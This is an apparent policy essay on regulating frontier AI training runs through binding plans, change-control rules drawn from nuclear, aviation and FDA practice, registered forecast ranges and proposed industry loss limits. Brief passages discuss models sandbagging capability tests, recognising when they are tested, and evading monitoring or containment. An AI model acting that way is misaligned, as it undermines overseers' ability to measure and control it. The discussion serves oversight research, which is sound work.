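The board focuses on the predictions. If it cannot confirm that the reasoning behind them is sound, it will probably refuse approval. A developer with a very new design may start with wide tolerance ranges and refine them during the run. Salvador thinks developers would have good reason to predict accurately, since they must pay for security they do not need if they forecast too high, and the run may be paused if they forecast too low.

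The authorization fixes the final design, the timeline, the breakdown of compute and the approved data centres. Inspectors check that the run matches these terms, and the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If the scores fall outside the tolerance range, the developer must revise the rest of its forecast, and the board can demand more security or stop the run.

While the model trains, the developer and the agency write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for release, and plan experiments to test each one. Salvador wants requirements as specific as the FAA's, such as the rule that emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 got 32. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. A model that passes gets a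 deployment card listing its permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. The developer must then keep retesting the model, report incidents and let inspectors in.

Salvador calls secret training runs a "shallow" problem, because few data centres can host them and the spending is hard to hide. Salvador considers it a "deep" problem to write a complete list of requirements, and another that the compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The threshold has become outdated so quickly that the agency could have reviewed most Claude models released in 2026 only by treating their designs as unusual.

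The account of the training phase also lacks a procedure for changing the plan partway through. Salvador would require a developer to repeat a large sample of the tests after fine-tuning a finished model to meet a requirement it had failed. But developers make many of their changes earlier, during the training run.

### What a plan would declare

The items on Belfield's list, such as dates, compute, data and expected capability, would all belong in a binding plan. The list leaves out the architecture, the post-training methods and the tools the model will learn to use, and the experience with reasoning models suggests that post-training matters too much to omit. A fuller plan might look like this:

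| Item | What the developer declares | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, separately | Hardware logs, electricity use, cloud bills |
| Pretraining data | Sources, number of tokens, amount of biology and hacking material | Read samples, and compare the data used with a digital fingerprint taken beforehand |
| Architecture | Number of parameters, layout, precision of the arithmetic | Read the configuration files and inspect a saved copy |
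| Post-training | Algorithm, types of task, rewards, length of reasoning | Read the code and the task list |
| Planned tools | Browsers, code-running software and other tools used in training or at release | Inspect the training environments |
| Expected results | Loss and test scores at each checkpoint | Test saved copies |

Compute is the easiest item to verify. *Certified Safe* describes proposals for cloud companies to confirm who their customers are, so that a developer could not split one model's training between two orders. Belfield notes that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, and that its power supply is often visible from satellites.

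The other items are harder to verify. A fingerprint can show that the data did not change after the developer submitted the plan, but not that the description of the data was accurate. An inspector can read all the post-training code without recognising which line will make the model much more capable. A regulator can inspect the tools the developer uses, but not those that users will add later.

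### How often developers change a run

Published accounts of large training runs describe frequent changes. Meta trained its OPT-175B model over about two months, during which hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). When the loss shot up, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, found that progress stalled, and switched back.

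Google had similar trouble with its largest PaLM model. The loss jumped on about 20 occasions during training, according to *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022). Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data.

Those changes were repairs, meant to bring the run back in line with the forecast, but other changes are meant to produce a better model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta adjusted the data mixture during pretraining. Meta added more mathematics to improve the model's reasoning, more non-English text, and more recent web pages, and it cut back on sources that had turned out to be poor.

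Requiring a regulator to approve every restart would halt training without teaching the regulator anything about safety. The extra mathematics, unlike a restart, changed what the model would be good at. If a developer added hacking exercises in the same way, a forecast based on the original training mixture would no longer apply.

### The nuclear test for changes

Nuclear regulators have long had to separate changes that matter from changes that do not. Under section 50.59, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner of a licensed reactor may alter the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC, unless the alteration affects the technical specifications in the licence or would do any of the following:

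- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analysed accident happens, or in its consequences
- cause more than a minimal increase in how likely an important part is to malfunction, or in the consequences
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- take a barrier that holds in radioactive material past its design limit, or alter that limit
- depart from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis

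The rule lists these as eight criteria, since the first three lines each combine two. The owner decides whether a change meets any of them, keeps a written evaluation, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The summaries are due every six months during construction under a combined licence.

The word "minimal" was added later. The older test was whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question", and NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to delete that term and allow minimal increases. The comparable test in the NRC's newer Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations adds that a change may not reduce defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection) by more than a minimal amount.

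AI regulators should copy the criterion about calculation methods. A reactor's owner needs approval to change a method of calculation unless the new results are more conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Without a similar rule, an AI developer whose forecast was too high could drop a few of its proxy runs, refit the curve and get a lower forecast.

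The nuclear rule is weaker against gradual change. It compares each change with the updated safety report and treats earlier changes as already part of it. Minimal increases can therefore add up, much as they do in a chain of reference models.

### Experience with changes at Vogtle

The company building the Vogtle reactors worked under a stricter version of the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations sorts information about their design, the AP1000, into tiers. Tier 1 is the certified core, which includes the ITAAC. A company needs an exemption to depart from it, which the NRC must refuse if the change would significantly reduce safety. Tier 2 is supporting detail, which the company may change without approval if the change passes a test almost identical to section 50.59. Tier 2* ("two star") covers details, such as the type of reactor coolant pump, that the NRC considered important enough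 to require its approval for every change. Some of these revert to ordinary Tier 2 after the plant first reaches full power.

The NRC put too much into Tier 2*. Nist and Lopez-Santiago mention edits to a bibliography that needed a licence amendment because the whole document was designated Tier 2*. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* explains that in 2018 the NRC let the company sort changes to Tier 2* information by their importance. Of the 24 Tier 2* topics, 15 got specific criteria for when to ask for approval, eight became subject to the ordinary Tier 2 test, and one had already lost the designation. The NRC agreed that amendments with no bearing on safety burden a company for no benefit, although the proposal drew a formal objection from within its staff.

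By August 2023 the NRC had finished reviewing 195 amendment requests for the two reactors. Approval took an average of 223 days from submission, with a median of 184, according to *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Kelli Roberts, the manager responsible for Vogtle's ITAAC. A review of average length would take more than twice as long as a three-month training run.

The NRC found faster methods. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report that it completed two reviews in 46 and 63 days under an expedited process for simple requests. They think 35 days is possible, including 30 for public comment. Southern Nuclear, which holds the licence with its partners, could also ask whether the NRC objected to a change. If it didn't, the company could make the change while the full review continued, and undo it if the NRC refused approval. Even so, the company asked in 2016 for an additional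 interim process for urgent changes.

An industry group wanted companies to have more freedom to make changes at their own risk before the regulator approves them, arguing that a nuclear plant poses no radiological danger before fuel loading. An AI developer can undo a change more easily than a builder can, by going back to a checkpoint and losing some compute. But somebody could steal the more capable model before the regulator refuses the change. Going ahead at one's own risk is therefore reasonable for repairs, but much less so for a change that might add dangerous abilities.

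### Aircraft designs and medical software

Aviation divides design changes more simply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates* classifies a change to an approved aircraft design as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Nearly all other changes are major. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the FAA may approve minor changes by an agreed method before it receives any data, while an applicant for a major change must supply supporting data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the company to get a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation.

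MARPA (2009), a trade association for makers of replacement aircraft parts, objected to draft FAA guidance that would have made companies classify each change as major or minor, because the regulation itself imposes no such duty. To avoid this dispute in AI training, a regulator should require the developer from the start to classify each change in writing before making it.

The bigger difficulty is choosing which characteristics should require new approval when they change. Aircraft engineers know that weight and balance affect whether a plane flies safely. The closest equivalents for a model are compute and number of parameters, but both can stay the same while a new training method makes the model far more capable.

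Since December 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device get FDA approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, measure its performance and issue updates.

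Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in chest scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. The company can issue an update that meets this threshold without another application, but the plan does not cover a version that finds only 93%. The law also requires any later device that uses this one for comparison to use the version from before the planned changes, which guards against drift.

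| Rule | When the company must ask | Who judges a change first | Main weakness for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, section 50.59 | The change does more than minimal harm to safety, or departs from the approved method of analysis | The reactor's owner, in writing | Small changes can add up |
| Aviation | The change is major, though minor changes also need a form of approval | Disputed in 2009 | Visible characteristics reveal little about abilities |
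| FDA change plans | The change is outside the approved plan and significant enough for a new application | The FDA, in advance | Nobody can list discoveries not yet made |

The FDA's approach suits changes that a developer can foresee, such as a different mixture of known data. For unforeseen changes, a regulator needs something like the test used in nuclear regulation, which focuses on a change's effects. That test depends on the owner being able to calculate those effects, which an AI developer often cannot do for a new training method. A developer that cannot show that a change would have minimal effect on dangerous capabilities should have to seek new approval.

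### What European law requires

European Union rules cover both planned training runs and modified models, but they don't make a training plan binding. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model meets the condition for "systemic risk", or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes such a risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute. According to its preamble, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will exceed this threshold.

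The notice is not an application, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer before training. In the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The rule about modified models comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion. The rule does not apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

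The guideline's one-third threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, about a ninth of the threshold. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's model, it would have created one of the first open reasoning models without reaching the threshold.

### A licence with permitted ranges

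A regulator could combine the FDA's advance approval with the nuclear test. The example below uses an invented model with 400 billion parameters. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and reinforcement learning takes another 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for a total of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Item | Approved plan | Changes the developer may make and record | Changes that need new approval |
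|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Up to 10% more | Any further increase |
| Pretraining data | 30 trillion tokens from listed sources | Up to 10% more text from those sources in similar proportions | New sources, and any additional biological sequences or attack code |
| Learning rate and restarts | Declared schedule | Restarts and repairs | Changes meant to beat the forecast loss |
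| Reinforcement learning compute | 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Up to 25% more | Any further increase |
| Reinforcement learning method | Declared algorithm, task types and reasoning length | More problems of the same types | A new algorithm or task type, or longer reasoning |
| Forecasting method | Declared curves and proxy runs | Corrections that raise the forecast | Corrections that lower it |

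Halfway through pretraining, the developer wants to add 2 trillion tokens of web text and ordinary code from the listed sources. This raises pretraining compute by 7%, to 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and lowers the final loss by only about 0.001 according to the Hoffmann formula. The developer can make the change without new approval and record it. If the new text were biological sequences, the change would need approval, even though its effect on the overall loss might be just as small.

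Next, the developer's researchers find a better algorithm for reinforcement learning. It uses no extra compute, and every other entry in the table stays the same. The change still needs new approval, because the forecast came from models trained with the old algorithm. The developer would have to repeat its smaller runs with the new algorithm and submit another forecast.

It is hard to tell which changes belong in this category. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the model's performance ceiling, yet an engineer could easily have recorded the change as a repair. A safer rule is to test every change of method on a small model, with and without the change, and to ask the regulator for approval if the scores differ noticeably. The tests must run long enough, since some methods that start slowly end up ahead.

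Finally, the developer wants to lengthen the run by tripling the planned reinforcement learning. Total compute would rise by only 20%, to 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is still below California's threshold. A licence that limited only total compute, with a tolerance of 25%, would have allowed the change. The rules in the table require the developer to ask for approval, but the regulator could answer within weeks because the method is familiar and published curves have held over a factor of two or three. On the example curve given earlier for reinforcement learning, tripling the compute from the midpoint raises the score from 40% to 50%. The regulator would have to decide whether the safety margin is large enough for that increase.

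All the ranges must be measured from the original plan. If they were measured from the latest version, the developer could increase its reinforcement learning by 25% five times in a row, tripling it without new approval.

### The price of a binding plan

The most obvious drawback of requiring new approval is delay. If a developer finds mid-run that its model is learning to cheat on its tasks, it should not have to wait six months to correct the rewards. In early 2023, the NRC issued emergency and other accelerated amendments so that workers could fix leaks and vibrations at Vogtle 3. An AI regulator would likewise need staff who can answer in days. It could also let the developer pause a run or strengthen security without approval.

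Secrecy is harder to deal with. Belfield observes that training dates may reveal when a company will release a model, and that a description of the data could help competitors or give evidence to copyright holders who want to sue. Even if only governments saw those parts, a company with a binding plan would have to disclose more than Belfield lists, because the plan includes the post-training methods. Officials would also learn about the company's latest discovery from every request for a change, and the regulator's files would attract thieves.

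*Certified Safe* notes that the FAA holds valuable aircraft designs and that they are not regularly stolen. Training methods may be easier to steal, since a good idea can fit on one page. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the plan at the developer's offices and taking away only a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change to the plan.

Approval is worth much less if the training plan is not binding. The inability argument's first claim is that the run will follow the declared plan. If a binding plan made that claim certain, overall confidence would rise only from 77% to 81%, because the other four claims would be no stronger. But if the developer could change the plan freely and had a 50% chance of doing so in a way that mattered, overall confidence would fall to 41%.

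Developers would have reason to request ranges so wide that the plan no longer limited anything. The regulator can discourage this by requiring the safety case to hold for the most capable model the ranges allow. In the example, the developer would have to base its forecast on 7.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of pretraining and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning. If a developer wanted advance permission to use any training method it discovered, its safety case would have to allow for an unexpected gain as large as the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

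## Approval that depends on what the run turns out to produce

A developer can follow its training plan exactly and still end up with a stronger model than anyone forecast. A regulator can therefore attach conditions to the results of the run as well as to the plan. Before training, the developer registers a forecast range for the results. If a result falls outside that range, the developer loses permission to continue until it has explained the result and made a new safety case.

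Salvador's scheme sets tolerance ranges of this kind at each checkpoint, and the acceptance criteria in nuclear licences apply the same principle to a finished plant. Some AI companies already do part of this voluntarily. Their safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without adequate safeguards. Those frameworks trigger action when a model gets close to such capabilities. Comparing results with a registered forecast also identifies a model that is still far from them but improving faster than its developer expected.

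### A worked example

Suppose that before training, a developer registers an expected loss of 0.74 to 0.76 at the end of pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of text, and expected scores on a general capability index at two points in reinforcement learning. Experts have put the danger threshold on that index at 180. The developer leaves a margin of 14 points for gains from better prompts and tools, so its safety case covers the finished model only if it scores 166 or less.

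| Measurement | Registered range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Score halfway through reinforcement learning | 152 to 158 | 163 |
| Score at the end of reinforcement learning | 158 to 166 | Not yet known |

The loss is on target, but the halfway score is five points above its range. A regulator that looked only at loss would let the run continue. The developer had expected the second half of reinforcement learning to add about seven points, which would now bring the score to 170, four more than the safety case allows. Training therefore stops, and the developer restricts access to the saved copies.

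There are at least three possible explanations. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, which the developer can check with freshly written questions. The testers may have used better software or a bigger token budget than the forecast assumed, in which case the developer's previous model should also score higher when retested the same way. If neither explanation holds, reinforcement learning has worked better than forecast, as it did for OpenAI's o1 and o3. The developer can then end training at 163 and have the model tested for dangerous capabilities, or make a new safety case for continuing.

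If the loss were 0.72, the developer should pause before reinforcement learning, because a better pretrained model may gain more from it. If the score were below its range, the model might be weak or might be underperforming on purpose, so testers should try fine-tuning it before they accept the result.

### How wide the range should be

A range that seems wide enough can be too narrow if the trend changes. A range of 0.02 covers about 11 months of progress at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for OpenAI's models up to early 2026, but less than seven weeks at the pace since then. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from February to November 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02, but the newer trend gives a fall of about 0.12, a difference of five times the width of the range. Proxy runs might have revealed the change.

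Narrow ranges also cause false alarms. If the developer registers ten independent measurements and each range has a 5% chance of a miss on the dangerous side, there is a 40% chance of at least one such miss. Reducing this to about 10% would require widening each range until its chance of such a miss is only 1%. A regulator could avoid many needless stoppages by requiring extra tests after a small miss and halting the run only after a large miss or several small ones.

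A developer might register a wide range to avoid missing it, so the safety case should have to hold for the strongest model in the range, as with a training plan. In the example, a developer that registered a final score of 158 to 175 would need to show that a model scoring 175 was safe, and would have only five points left for later improvements.

### Precursor abilities as triggers

General scores indicate danger only indirectly, so a regulator could also set conditions on precursors, the component skills that a dangerous ability requires. Apollo Research proposes arranging these on a scale from basic skills to "red lines", where the risk becomes unacceptable. Developers would report a precursor to a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, as soon as they found it and before releasing the model. These bodies would warn one another, and would protect the information more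 strictly the closer the precursor was to a red line. Companies could also use the scale to set finer triggers in their own safety policies.

For cyberattacks, an approval might include a scale like this one:

| What the model does in tests | What follows |
|---|---|
| Finds a known flaw in practice code | The developer records the result |
| Exploits the flaw without help | The developer tells the regulator and tests twice as often |
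| Combines several flaws to move between computers | Training pauses until security is stronger |
| Takes over a whole practice network | Permission ends, and further training needs a new safety case |

This is easier to forecast, because the forecaster doesn't need to know when the model will reach each step, only that it won't pass several steps between tests. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about precursors apply here, because two abilities that depend on the same underlying skill might appear together. The developer can check for this in saved copies of its earlier models. If the last two steps appeared in the same copy, the regulator should require training to pause at the second step.

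### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Registered ranges differ between developers, but on 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits for all frontier developers, "based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki asks developers to commit to not crossing a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. An industry standard would specify the first limit and what developers must achieve to go beyond it, and later limits would follow.

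The proposal is still an outline. Pachocki gives neither a figure for the first limit nor a date, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the proposal.

A limit on loss is practical because a developer can easily measure loss throughout pretraining. If the limit were 0.70, the developer could stop in time even if its forecast had been wrong. It would have to stop while loss was still somewhat above 0.70, because lowering the learning rate at the end of a run usually reduces loss further. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit also reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as calling perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

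Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. If companies had to stop when average loss fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

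Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that nobody was making a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is easy. If the passage takes up 6,000 bytes, dividing each model's total loss by 6,000 gives both the same score, about 0.17. But the companies would also need to measure loss on the same text, and that text must not be in any of their training data. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, and an independent body would probably have to hold a shared sample. Registered ranges avoid this problem because each model is compared only with its own developer's forecast.

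### Kaplan's objections and his alternative

Kaplan welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued on 4 December that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", which an inability argument needs.

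The second is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. This is possible because loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on whether it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. For example, a developer could reduce every probability its model gives by 5% and spread the difference evenly over all possible tokens. The model would rank the tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by up to 0.05, enough to hide about four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

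An auditor who ran the model could probably detect that trick. A developer that left out training text resembling the test sample, planning to add it in post-training, would be harder to detect. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developer's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, a badly designed limit could make models less safe without making them less capable. Lorica reports that Kaplan also worries companies could spend the time under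 a cap finding better training methods.

Kaplan wants developers to track three other things:

- the overall capability of the model after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Faisal describes these as a replacement for a single cap on loss, while 凤凰网科技 says developers would use them alongside the cap. The second account fits better with Kaplan's offer to collaborate. The capability score would have flagged o3, but it comes too late to stop pretraining, so it makes sense to keep the loss cap as well. The evasion test is the most useful of the three for a control argument because it directly checks whether a model can get around its containment measures.

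The speed of AI research is the hardest to verify. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A regulator checking registered results would need similar access.

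### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require of itself a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, according to the statement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

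As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this period at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates what these steps would achieve. The figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and are very uncertain.

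| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. But Lifland's figure measures lost time, and the delay may do more for safety than that suggests. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its servers, the new weights will be harder to steal from the day they exist. As a condition, the delay also requires only a judgement about whether the company is ready, not a forecast of the model's abilities.

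The waiting period gives testers time to compare a new model with its forecast before the model helps build the next one. Two weeks is short for this, since testers who find something unexpected need time to explain it. The waiting period also doesn't protect against theft of the model or against other uses of it inside the company.

Some critics would avoid setting conditions on models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that a cap limit the share spent on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. An auditor can measure compute without knowing what a model can do. However, a cap slows the whole field without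 showing whether any particular model is safe, so it can give a regulator more time but can't replace a safety case.

### Whether conditions can replace prediction

Conditions on results are attractive because measuring a model is easier than forecasting it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that "if-then" commitments, under which a developer acts once a model reaches a threshold, suit people with very different expectations about AI progress. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year and someone who expects one in 2040 can agree on what to do when it arrives, but would find it harder to agree on whether to permit a run if that decision depended on a forecast. Open Philanthropy also thinks, however, that capability tests are not on track to be as reliable as these commitments require.

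Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine approval regulation, in which a company must carry out experiments and a government licence depends at least partly on the results. They argue that copying this system directly would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain to be given reliable probabilities, the risks can spread, and many different parties build and use a model. They see more promise in learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

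A registered forecast helps with the first problem because it identifies the run and checkpoint the permission covers. It does little about the second, since no one can register a range for an ability they haven't thought of.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block training, internal use and release when the risk is unacceptable, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, similarly says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after reaching a limit. Pachocki's proposal depends on that evidence, so its milestone will need as much work as its limit.

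Harm can also occur before the test, if someone steals a saved copy or the model acts harmfully while still in training. More frequent tests shorten the period in which this can happen, but the developer must still decide at the start of the run how much security it needs, and that requires either a forecast or a worst-case assumption.

Repeated tests may also miss an ability. Suppose each test has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous ability. If four tests fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is under 1%. If they share the same blind spot, the chance is still 30%. A shared blind spot is a serious possibility, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. Pachocki expects that models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 will be more aware that they are being tested, and that the main current methods of checking alignment will work less well on them. The conditions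 for approval would therefore become less reliable when they matter more.

A regulator might not stop a nearly finished model, because the developer's losses would be large, certain and public, while the harm avoided would be uncertain and perhaps impossible to prove. Governments can sometimes act anyway, as in June 2026, when American export controls forced two of Anthropic's finished models out of public access. But restricting access to a model is easier than making a company abandon it, and the weights still exist afterwards. A regulator could reduce the pressure by making suspension automatic. Permission would end whenever a result fell outside its range, and officials would have to decide to restore it and publish their reasons.

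Conditional approval still requires forecasts, but each covers a much shorter stretch of training. Each time a regulator lets a run continue, it predicts that nothing terrible will happen before the next test. Published curves for reinforcement learning have held over a factor of two or three in compute, so a regulator could require a test and a new forecast each time the developer doubles its reinforcement learning compute. For a run with 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning, tests at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> would keep every forecast after the first within that range. The first forecast, up to 0.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, would have no earlier part of the curve to extend, and that stretch could still be long enough for the model to learn a dangerous skill.
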